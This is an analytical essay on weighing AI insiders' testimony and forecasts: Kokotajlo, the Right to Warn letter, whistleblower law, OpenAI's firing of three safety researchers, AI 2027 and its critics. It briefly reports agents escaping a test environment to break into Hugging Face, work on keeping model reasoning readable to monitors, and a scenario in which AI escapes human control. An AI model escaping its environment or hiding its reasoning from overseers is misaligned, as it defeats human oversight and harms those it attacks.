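Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher now better known for his forecasts, left OpenAI in April 2024. He said he had lost confidence that it "would behave responsibly around the time of AGI", and he refused to sign the exit agreement. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the vested equity he risked at nearly $2 million. That equity made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

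Altman's promise meant that Kokotajlo would not lose the shares. That hardly weakens the signal, which depends on what he expected to lose when he decided, and in April he had little reason to think OpenAI would back down. Hinton, by comparison, gave up far less by leaving Google at 75.

Kokotajlo's refusal is very good evidence that he wanted to be free to criticise OpenAI and thought he would need to be. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI was behaving irresponsibly, because that inference relies on his judgement as well as his sincerity. It is weaker still as evidence about when AGI will arrive.

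His refusal also didn't release him from his duty of confidentiality. He could say that he had lost confidence in the company, but he couldn't publish the internal documents that might have shown readers why. This is a general problem with testimony from AI companies, because confidentiality lets people share their forecasts and opinions, which outsiders mostly can't check, but not the observations that outsiders could check against records or other witnesses.

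### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the thirteen were current or former OpenAI employees and the other two came from Google DeepMind, according to Time. Six signatories were anonymous, including all those who still worked at OpenAI.

The signatories argued that AI companies have substantial non-public information about what their systems can do, how well the safeguards work and how likely various kinds of harm are. The companies had only weak obligations to share it with governments and none to share it with the public. "We do not think they can all be relied upon to share it voluntarily," the signatories wrote, in a passage quoted by Quartz. Employees could fill the gap, but confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies.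 Ordinary whistleblower law didn't help much, because it mostly protects people who report crimes, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were legal.

The signatories asked AI companies to make four commitments:

1. Don't make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and don't punish such criticism by withholding vested pay.
2. Give current and former employees an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
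3. Let them raise concerns in public as well, provided they protect trade secrets.
4. Don't retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

OpenAI had largely conceded the first of these a few weeks earlier. The fourth is a much bigger demand, because in practice the employee would decide when the other channels have failed. An employee who judged badly could reveal a design to a competitor or show an attacker how to get past a safeguard. The signatories accepted that people should not release confidential information unnecessarily, but companies and employees will often disagree about what is necessary.

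OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and already had an anonymous hotline for staff. The hotline meets part of the second demand, but it doesn't provide the independent organisation, which matters most to an employee complaining about the people who read the hotline's messages.

The signatories were well placed to know that their employers held information the public lacked. The next month, for example, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety testing of its GPT-4 Omni model into one week to meet a launch date. OpenAI said it "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. Hinton and Bengio also endorsed the letter, but neither had worked at OpenAI, so their endorsements supported the principle without adding evidence about what was happening there.

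### Who speaks when speaking is expensive

In the earlier example of the selective witness, her silence lowers a reader's estimate from 10% to about 5%. If she were under an agreement like OpenAI's, and only one in ten people who would otherwise have spoken defied it, her chance of speaking would fall from 0.6 to 0.06 for a true claim and from 0.2 to 0.02 for a false one. She would then stay silent with probability 0.94 or 0.98, so her silence would lower the estimate only from 10% to 9.6%. The agreement would remove nearly all the information from her silence, but if she did speak, her statement would be as strong evidence as before, with a likelihood ratio of 3.

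Mild remarks lose their value as evidence in the same way. A non-disparagement agreement permits praise, so a former employee risks nothing by writing a warm farewell message, which may be all they are allowed to write.

It is tempting to conclude that things must be worse than former employees say. But contented people also stay quiet, for the ordinary reason that few people call a journalist to report that their old job was fine. Imagine that 100 people leave a company, of whom 30 are seriously worried about its conduct and 70 are not. Seven of the contented ones say something nice in public. What an outsider hears then depends on how many of the worried ones speak:

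| | Worried people who speak | Contented people who speak | Worried share of the voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 15 of 30 | 7 of 70 | 68% |
| An agreement that some defy | 3 of 30 | 7 of 70 | 30% |
| An agreement that almost nobody defies | 1 of 30 | 7 of 70 | 13% |

The true share is 30% in every row. A reader who counts only the people who speak out will think the company much worse than it is in the first row and much better than it is in the last. In the middle row the two distortions cancel, though nobody outside could know that. These numbers are invented. Real cases are difficult to judge because outsiders rarely know how many people left without saying anything.

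A gag also changes which worries people hear about. An engineer who thinks the company rushed one round of testing won't risk $2 million to say so, but someone who believes the company may help end human life might, and would probably feel obliged to. The public therefore hears from too few critics, and those it does hear are more alarmed than the typical critic. Moderate complaints about sloppy procedures are the most likely to go unheard, and they may well be the most useful, because somebody could check them and the company could fix the problems.

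Speaking out is easier for a researcher with wealthy friends, or with friends who will admire the sacrifice, than for a colleague with a mortgage and a work visa. People who leave also differ from people who stay. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight people known for their concerns about AI safety who had recently left OpenAI by May 2024. Some left quietly. Jan Leike, who had helped lead Saunders's team, said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been struggling to get enough computing power, though OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's total. The eight departures suggest that OpenAI's safety staff thought something was wrong, but people hired to worry about safety were not a random sample of the company's employees.

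The best remedy is an anonymous survey of all current and former staff, with a published response rate, which would reach the contented and the mildly annoyed as well as the committed. Without one, readers can still look for testimony that was less risky to give. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 calling for slower development, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Calling on the whole industry to slow down is much safer than accusing one's own employer, so these signatories were probably a broader group than the thirteen signatories of 2024. However, their signatures are also less informative about any one company.

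### Which warnings the law protects

The thirteen signatories' complaint about whistleblower law was accurate in 2024 and is still partly true. Federal law has long protected US government employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, even if no one has broken a law. Private-sector employees have no general equivalent. Sayidali and colleagues, who are campaigning for a stronger law, point out that most state laws protect only reports of illegal conduct, though New York's is an exception.

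Three measures deal specifically with AI companies. California's SB 53 came into force in January 2026. Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The EU's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025, and from August 2026 the EU's general whistleblower directive was due to protect people who report breaches of its AI Act.

| | Whom it protects | Do lawful dangers count? | Whom they may tell |
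|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Yes, but only catastrophic ones | The state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or investigators inside the company |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | Current and former employees, and independent contractors | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific | Regulators, Congress and superiors |
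| EU channel and directive | Workers, former workers, contractors and others with a work connection | Only if the conduct also breaches EU rules or defeats their purpose | The AI Office and national authorities, and the public as a last resort |

SB 53 protects employees who report violations of the law itself or a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. It leaves out many people who might notice a problem, such as an engineer on a product team. The federal bill would cover more kinds of concern and more people. It remained pending on 5 November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), after Grassley had tried in late September to get it through the Senate by unanimous consent. The Legal 500 lists contractors among the people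 the bill would protect, while Sayidali and colleagues attribute that extension to a nearly identical amendment to the annual defence bill.

The EU's whistleblower directive seems to give the least protection to warnings about lawful dangers. But the AI Act requires makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a company that ignores such a risk may be breaking the law, and an employee who warns about it may be reporting a breach. The directive's protection depends on the laws of EU member states, so it offers much less to an engineer in San Francisco than to one in Paris.

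Sayidali and colleagues apply American whistleblower rules to the Hugging Face break-in. Existing federal law might not have protected an employee who warned the government beforehand that OpenAI's agents might escape from their test environment. SB 53 might not have either, unless the employee could reasonably have expected a catastrophe rather than a break-in at one company. The federal bill would probably have protected the employee.

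Congress could also weaken existing protections. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control, according to the office of one of the wider package's sponsors. The effect on SB 53's whistleblower rules depends on the final text.

Even under the strongest of these laws, the public would hear a selected sample of insiders' views. SB 53 and the federal bill protect people who go to officials or their own managers, but not those who go to a newspaper or an independent research group. The thirteen signatories had asked for protection in both of those cases. Its absence became important in the autumn of 2026.

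### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates dangerous AI abilities and was examining the break-in from outside.

The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, carried by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. All three researchers had been pushing OpenAI to keep its models' reasoning readable. Current models write out much of their reasoning in text, which investigators had used to work out what the agents did to Hugging Face. The researchers worried that new designs would let models do more of their reasoning unseen. Ryan Greenblatt, then at the nonprofit Redwood Research, had drafted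 a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni helped write a similar proposal inside OpenAI and shared a version with Greenblatt. Balesni says he had removed company secrets and had permission to talk to Greenblatt.

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source, and its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. They found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages in their chats with Greenblatt on the encrypted app Signal. About a week later OpenAI dismissed all three.

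OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that their concerns about safety had nothing to do with the firings. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement in which the company's research leaders described a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had admitted in their open letter. OpenAI told NPR, in a report carried by KJZZ, that each researcher had broken the rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI has not published details.

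The researchers say they never shared confidential information outside the company and never received a written explanation. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Wang says OpenAI told her she was fired for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove that access, and says she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI told the Journal it had no problem with the access itself, so its objection is unclear. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information.

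OpenAI's account and the researchers' could both be true. Someone could break a rule on handling information without leaking anything, by discussing a permitted subject with a permitted person on an app the company hasn't approved. OpenAI confirmed that it had not approved Signal, but said this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley, but they also erased the record that might have cleared him.

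OpenAI's motive is harder to establish. It could have fired the three researchers to silence them, or equally because they had been careless with its most valuable secrets. It would be understandable for OpenAI to guard its designs closely, since Anthropic also withholds details of model architecture from METR while giving METR's staff "employee-like access" to much else. The most useful evidence would be how OpenAI treated other employees who did the same things. The Journal reports that investigators questioned other people too. If some of them had also used Signal with outsiders but had never criticised the company's plans, and they kept their jobs, that would point strongly to retaliation. Balesni himself allows for a more innocent explanation. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that he told followers part of him hoped it was "a badly executed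 investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep".

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Altman about the firing of "apparent whistleblowers". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that they asked him to promise not to fire people for sharing safety information, and to keep OpenAI's pause on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place. They also sent 11 groups of questions to be answered by 13 November. They asked what the three fired employees had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups.

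The lawmakers' letter relies heavily on newspaper reports, so it is not independent evidence of retaliation. Casar had also made up his mind early. "Looks like they're firing whistleblowers," he said on the day the news broke, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. But the letter also draws attention to a more serious allegation, reported by The New York Times, that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. Casar had asked OpenAI about its security failures in August, and the lawmakers say its reply did not mention those warnings. If the report is accurate, employees saw the danger in advance, but the public learned of it only after the damage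 was done.

The dismissals may keep people quiet even if OpenAI had good reasons for them. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. He is not a neutral source, but the fear would be reasonable, because staff don't know exactly what the three did wrong and so can't be sure of avoiding it. Korbak has asked for a published rule on how staff may talk to outside evaluators, and such a rule would help whichever side is right.

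The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to cut ties with METR. That has not happened. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists METR among them. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of what Altman promised in September. One of the four, Apollo Research, has published its conditions. It can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so, whereas in early 2024 OpenAI's former employees could not disclose the restrictions on what they could say.

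## Daniel Kokotajlo and AI 2027: a former employee with a forecasting record

Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused OpenAI's exit agreement, now leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit in Berkeley. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. People who believe him cite his work in OpenAI's governance division from 2022 to 2024 and his 2021 forecast of the next five years, which turned out unusually well. Journalists often treat the two as a single credential, although he wrote the forecast before he joined OpenAI.

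### What the job could have taught him

Kokotajlo trained as a philosopher, at Notre Dame and then at the University of North Carolina. At OpenAI he worked on policy rather than building models. In Collins and Evans's terms, that work would have given him good interactional expertise in machine learning but not necessarily contributory expertise.

Someone in his position could still learn things that outsiders couldn't, such as how well unreleased models performed, how long the company held them back, and how executives behaved when a safety concern threatened a launch date. Since he can't publish most of this, readers have to guess how much it affects his forecasts.

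Kokotajlo has said that his inside knowledge affects his forecasts rather little. After ChatGPT came out, he added a note to *What 2026 looks like*, his 2021 forecast, saying that he now expected advanced AI somewhat sooner, mostly because of public information rather than anything he had seen at OpenAI. The remark is more believable because he gained nothing by playing down his inside knowledge, though he was still an employee and wouldn't have wanted to seem to be leaking secrets.

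The summary on the *AI 2027* website, which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists "experience at OpenAI" among what informed the scenario, along with trends, wargames, expert feedback and earlier forecasting successes. But the argument for the scenario's dates uses public data, which anyone can check. Kokotajlo's experience should help more with the picture of life inside an AI company, and even that knowledge goes out of date. *AI 2027* put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals. By February 2026, nearly two years after he left OpenAI, Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland thought the real lead was two months at most.

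### What he got right and wrong in 2021

Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* (2021) more than a year before ChatGPT was released. He imagined the future one year at a time, describing 2022, then 2023 as if his account of 2022 had come true, and so on to 2026. He expected events to diverge quickly from his story, and challenged anyone who criticised him for this to produce an equally detailed forecast of their own from 2021 that had done better.

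*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) is the most systematic outside assessment of Kokotajlo's forecasts, covering 35 claims about 2022 to 2024. The evaluator judged 19 totally correct, 9 ambiguous or partly correct and 7 totally incorrect. (The paper gives totals of 8 and 6 for the last two groups, but its yearly figures add up to 9 and 7.) The totally correct share fell from 7 of 9 claims for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024, as we'd expect for forecasts further ahead.

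The blogger Scott Alexander was more generous. "He got it all right," he wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, before conceding several errors. Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, so he had an interest in its lead author's reputation. Where the table names his blog, the verdict is his, and the other verdicts come from comparing Kokotajlo's predictions with what happened.

| Claim, and the year it describes | What happened | Verdict |
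|---|---|---|
| Companies turn language models into chatbots that are fun but erratic (2022) | ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 | Hit |
| Developers improve models by letting them run longer before answering, rather than by making them bigger (2025) | "Reasoning" models did this from late 2024 | Hit |
| Researchers set traps that make AIs behave treacherously, and few people are shocked (2025) | Several developers published such tests, and critics called them contrived | Hit |
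| Hundreds of millions of people regularly talk to chatbots (2026) | They do | Hit |
| The US and China fight over chips with export controls (2024) | The US imposed controls in late 2022 | Astral Codex Ten counts the date as wrong, but the claim is true of 2024 |
| AI plays the board game Diplomacy as well as human experts (2025) | It did so in late 2022 | Miss, by about three years |
| AI-powered propaganda pervades American social media (2024) | Nothing on that scale appeared | Miss, according to Astral Codex Ten |
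| Kamala Harris wins the presidency (2024, mentioned in passing) | Donald Trump won | Miss |
| The Western internet splits into a left-wing and a right-wing territory, each with its own censorship (2026) | Most people still share the same few platforms | Miss |
| Hype about AI begins to fade (2024) | Nobody has an agreed measure of hype | Too vague |
| The largest models have about half a trillion parameters (2023) | Leading companies stopped publishing the figure | Impossible to score |

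Kokotajlo's correct predictions are mostly about technology, and his wrong ones are mostly about politics and society. Hinton's forecast about radiologists failed in the same way. Kokotajlo's record is therefore a better reason to trust him on what AI systems will be able to do than on how governments and voters will react.

The published forecast also stops before the most dramatic part. In a note he added later, Kokotajlo said that in 2021 his median date for advanced AI had been about 2029, and that in his unfinished draft for 2027 AI took over the world. He worried that readers who expected nothing like that for twenty years had agreed with the forecast without noticing where it was heading. We should believe him about the draft, but because he didn't publish it, his good record comes from the less dramatic years before 2027.

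Kokotajlo has also recalled that people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic thought the 2021 post was about right. Some of the credit therefore belongs to a well-informed circle who saw earlier than most people what language models could become. Their agreement also suggests that he could forecast about as well as the insiders before he became one.

### The scenario and its reception

Kokotajlo wrote *AI 2027* with Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and Alexander helped turn it into a readable story. The story follows a fictional company called OpenBrain, which uses AI to speed up its own AI research. By March 2027 OpenBrain has a "superhuman coder", which helps to build superintelligent AI by the end of the year. In one ending, companies and countries keep racing until AI escapes human control and kills everyone, while in the other people slow down in time to prevent this.

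The team wrote the scenario in stages, tested it in wargames and collected comments from hundreds of people, some of whom saw only parts. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said they wanted it to be as plausible as such a detailed scenario could be. Each added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true but gives readers more to check. He said the overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they started writing. By the time *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, and none of the other authors had a median of 2027 either.

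Press coverage left out much of this. Kevin Roose of The New York Times reported that several of Kokotajlo's earlier predictions had "proved prescient", which was fair. Fortune introduced him as a "former OpenAI researcher" and The Guardian as a "leading AI expert". Inc. ran a headline saying he had predicted that AI would end humanity in 2027, although extinction was one of two endings and 2027 was no longer his best guess. Almost a million people visited the website within weeks, Vice-President JD Vance reportedly read the scenario, and Kokotajlo later testified in New York.

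### titotal's critique of the timelines model

*AI 2027* came with five research supplements, one of which used a computer model to estimate when a superhuman coder would arrive. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025), the pseudonymous physicist titotal, who had read the code as well as the description, argued that the model's basic structure had little justification.

In the model, a superhuman coder is an AI that can do an AI researcher's coding 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. The simpler of the model's two methods starts from METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task that the best AI completes 80% of the time. Task length is measured by how long the work takes a person, and the forecasters set the horizon at 15 minutes for early 2025. Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years, while Nikola Jurkovic, the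 other main forecaster, guessed a month and a half.

The forecasters gave about 40% probability to an "exponential" curve, on which the horizon doubles every 4.5 months. They gave another 40% or so to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The doublings then take 4.5 months, 4.05 months, 3.65 months and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into a finite time:

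4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

If H₀ is the starting horizon, T₀ the first doubling time and α the reduction at each doubling, the horizon at time t is:

H(t) = H₀ × (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

The bracket reaches zero when t = T₀/α, and the horizon becomes infinite. After that the formula produces nonsense, such as the complex number titotal got when calculating the horizon for 2030.

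Neither H₀ nor the horizon a superhuman coder needs has any effect on when the curve reaches infinity. The table shows how long each curve takes to reach Lifland's ten years, or about 20,000 working hours, before the model's other adjustments:

| Starting horizon | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 234 months | 45 months |

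On the superexponential curve, making the starting AI 60 billion times worse delays the forecast by only eight months. A Reddit user had found this by entering a starting time horizon of 15 nanoseconds into the full simulation. The median date moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still mid-2026.

titotal accepts that a curve can be a good approximation for a few years even if it eventually breaks down. But the choice of 10% then needs a good reason, and the forecasters had treated it as certain while varying less important numbers. They argued that companies were releasing models sooner after training them. titotal pointed out that this would make recent progress look faster than it was, so it counted against them. They also argued that going from one-week to one-year tasks takes fewer new skills than going from one-hour to one-week tasks. That is plausible for people but less clearly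 true of AI systems, which learn from examples and have far fewer examples of year-long projects.

titotal found several other problems:

- Even the "exponential" curve rose faster than exponentially, because the model separately assumed that AI would speed up AI research. Running this assumption backwards implied that progress was already 66% faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic's own estimate of the effect was 3% to 30%.
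- The more complicated method, which the forecasters preferred, supposedly began by fitting a curve to scores on a research test called RE-Bench. The code never used that curve. The forecasters had entered their own dates instead.
- A graph that the team shared online did not come from the model. Its caption gave a reduction of 15% per doubling rather than 10%.

METR had only 11 data points, and very different curves fit so few points equally well. titotal drew two curves that were almost indistinguishable up to 2025, but by 2030 one had reached infinity and the other a horizon of a few months.

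Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They agreed that the graph misrepresented the model, removed the argument about release dates, promised to explain the RE-Bench step properly and paid titotal a $500 reward. They defended using judgement where data don't exist, and still thought a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility. Lifland's revised model, already on the website, gave medians of 2029 and 2030 but still a 25–40% chance by the end of 2027. Lifland first wrote that the critique wouldn't move their overall median significantly, but later crossed that out and wrote that it plausibly would.

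titotal has no public name or credentials and claimed no expertise in AI. None of that mattered, because the model was about 300 lines of public code and anyone could rerun it. The critic made a mistake too, by accusing the team of leaving out a number that was in one of their tables, and corrected it. *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* welcomed the substance but thought titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data, and disliked the word "bad" in the title. *The Practical Value of Flawed Models*, which defends using imperfect models, came from a reader who had already set the chance of superexponential growth to about zero in his own runs because it looked suspicious.

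One commenter on titotal's post never put much weight on the technical analysis, and mostly took *AI 2027* as evidence that people with a good record found these dates plausible. That seems the right way to read it after the critique. The model shows how the forecasters were thinking, but the dates depend heavily on their intuition, and how far to trust that intuition depends on their record.

### How the authors graded themselves

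In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo compared their predictions for 2025 with what had happened. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on measurable quantities at about 65% of the forecast pace. This figure measures the speed of progress, not the share of predictions that came true.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
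| Leading company's annualised revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's value reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | The model's central path to a superhuman coder in March 2027 | 1.04 times the forecast pace |
| The same horizon | The mistaken graph | 0.66 times the forecast pace |

The last two rows grade the same events. Progress matched the model's schedule but was a third slower than the graph's, so anyone relying on the graph would have misjudged how the forecast was doing. The 1.04 figure doesn't show that the superexponential curve is right, because a steady exponential with a fast doubling time would also have fitted a single year.

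The lowest grade, 17%, was for "uplift", meaning how much AI speeds up the software side of AI research. A co-author explained in a comment on Second Thoughts that the score mostly reflected a revised starting point. After *AI 2027* came out, METR published a controlled trial in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools. The authors therefore lowered their estimate for early 2025, and their new estimate for the end of the year was about what they had originally assumed for its beginning. AI Futures Project conceded to another reader that the grade was arguably too harsh.

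The authors could have published a higher score. The 15 individual predictions have a mean score of 75% and a median of 84%, but 7 of them concern computing power, so the authors averaged by category instead and got 58–66%. Choosing the lower figure makes their grading more believable. They were also open about easy predictions, admitting that one passage was already true when they published it.

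A pace score has a built-in bias, because it treats every shortfall as a delay. Early figures could show 65% of the forecast pace even if AI progress were about to level off for good. *AI 2027 Tracker*, an outside count from April 2026, has a similar weakness, because it has no category for failed predictions. It lists 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track, 4 as behind, 13 as "emerging" and 9 as not yet testable. It does identify one striking success, when Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of unknown software flaws about a year earlier than *AI 2027* predicted an AI would.

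### Do the moving dates count against him?

Kokotajlo has changed his median date several times:

| When | Median | For what |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | About 2029 | Advanced AI, not precisely defined |
| When he began writing *AI 2027* | About 2027 | The events of the scenario |
| Spring 2025 | 2028 | The same |
| November 2025 | The 2030s | AGI |
| February 2026 | 2029 | Full automation of coding |

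In April 2026 his team moved its dates earlier again because AI programming tools had improved quickly. In August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved them slightly earlier still. The update used another new milestone, the "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Such changes of definition explain some of the apparent movement in the table, since AI could automate coding long before it matches people at most intellectual work.

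Forecasters are supposed to respond to evidence, so refusing to change a predicted date would be worse than changing it repeatedly, though critics can say that a forecaster who keeps changing the date can never be wrong. A better test is whether anyone could have predicted the direction of the changes. If a forecaster makes his date a year later every year, he should have seen the pattern and made one big change at the start. Kokotajlo's dates have moved both earlier and later, as we would expect if he were responding to news, though random changes of mind would look the same.

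A forecast still counts after the forecaster revises it. Suppose Kokotajlo gave a superhuman coder a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and a sceptic gave it 5%. If it doesn't arrive by then, the likelihood ratio favours the sceptic by 0.95 to 0.5, or about 2 to 1, whereas if it does, the ratio favours Kokotajlo by 10 to 1. A median date should pass without the event half the time, so one such miss is only mild evidence against him.

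The date by which he is 90% sure would be a much tougher test. If it passed uneventfully, the evidence would favour a sceptic who had given the event a 30% chance by then over him by a ratio of 7 to 1. *AI 2027* also makes predictions that readers can check sooner. It predicts that in 2026 the leading company will have revenue of $55 billion a year and be worth $2.5 trillion, and that by the end of the year AI will speed up the software side of AI research by a factor of 1.9. On the central path of its model, AI's time horizon reaches about three working weeks by then. The revenue forecast has held up well. Slow growth in both the horizon and the measured speed-up would count most against him, because the scenario depends on AI doing AI research.

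Sceptics' forecasts need the same scrutiny. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) calls Kokotajlo's scenario "way off" and predicts that by the end of 2027 nothing particularly scary will have happened and AI will still not be "meaningfully" improving itself. The writer deserves credit for going on record. But some readers would say that the Hugging Face break-in has already refuted the first prediction, and the second is hard to judge because people could easily disagree about what "meaningfully" means.

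### How much a good record can show

Most of Kokotajlo's 35 graded claims depend on one idea, that language models would keep improving and companies would turn them into popular products. Once that proved true, many of the claims were likely to come true together, so we can't count them as 35 separate tests.

By a standard formula, n claims with an average correlation of ρ carry roughly as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Excluding the nine partial results leaves 26 claims, of which 19 were hits and 7 were misses. If their average correlation is 0.3, they carry about as much information as three independent claims.

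Suppose that an exceptional forecaster gets 70% of such claims right and an ordinary well-informed one gets 50%. If the 26 claims were independent, Kokotajlo's record would be about 17 times as likely for an exceptional forecaster as for an ordinary one. That would raise a reader's estimate of the chance that he is exceptional from 10% to 65%. If the claims provide only as much evidence as three independent ones, the ratio is about 1.4 and the estimate rises to 13%. The correlation between the claims and the success rates are guesses. The rate for an ordinary forecaster matters most, and nobody knows it because so few people wrote anything comparable in 2021. If Kokotajlo's friends at the AI companies would have scored as well as he did, his record shows that the whole group was well informed.

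Generous marking can inflate a record as well. Kokotajlo was right 54% of the time if we count his partial results as misses, and 80% if we count them as hits. The range is wider for State of AI Report, an annual industry review that grades its own forecasts. Its *Predictions* (2026) recorded 2 hits, 5 partials and 3 misses for 2025, which is 20% if the partials count as misses and 70% if they count as hits. It sensibly warns readers to be suspicious of the partials because its own staff award them.

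Hindsight also distorts judgement, because people remember the forecasters who turned out to be right. *2025 in AI predictions* lists several who were wrong. Elon Musk said AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025, and the programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of that year. If one of them had been right by luck, newspapers might now be praising his foresight. This concern applies less to Kokotajlo than to most, since his 2021 post was unusually detailed and AI researchers were discussing it before anyone knew how it would turn out. Still, far fewer people would have heard of *AI 2027* if its lead author's earlier forecast had been wrong.

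Forecasters can make their records much easier to judge by attaching probabilities to their predictions in advance. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews ten predictions, two in each of five areas. In each area, the writer had given AI about an 80% chance of managing one task that year and about a 20% chance of managing a harder one. After enough forecasts like these, anyone can check whether the 80% predictions come true about 80% of the time. The 2021 post had no probabilities like these, so a reader can't tell which claims Kokotajlo was confident about and which he included to fill out the story.

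Even an excellent record of predicting AI progress would not show that a forecaster is right about its effects. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* notes that two people can expect the same test scores and still disagree about when AI will transform the world, because one thinks the tests mean less. Such a record is even weaker evidence for the claim that AI will turn against people. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* observed that predictions about revenue and test scores are graded strictly, but that nobody can grade a statement such as "the model was aligned" until something goes badly wrong. Kokotajlo considers *AI 2027* harder to get right than his 2021 post, because after about two years of ordinary progress it describes machines taking over AI research, which nobody has seen happen.

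## Leopold Aschenbrenner: what investors' money adds to a forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a German-born investor who used to work at OpenAI, thinks AGI could arrive by 2027. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, the month Kokotajlo left. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay about the coming decade of AI, and then started a hedge fund of the same name to bet on its predictions. By mid-2026 the fund had made so much money that admirers treated him as an oracle, but in July it lost two-thirds of its value.

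### From a charity to a hedge fund

Aschenbrenner entered Columbia University at 15 and graduated top of his class at 19, according to Sharon Goldman's *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit* (2025). In February 2022 he joined the five-person team of the FTX Future Fund, Sam Bankman-Fried's charity. Protos' *Former FTX member Leopold Aschenbrenner's $20B AI fund blows up* (2026) reports that he resigned that November, a day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. Some of the charity's money turned out to belong to FTX's customers, though there is no evidence that the charity's staff knew.

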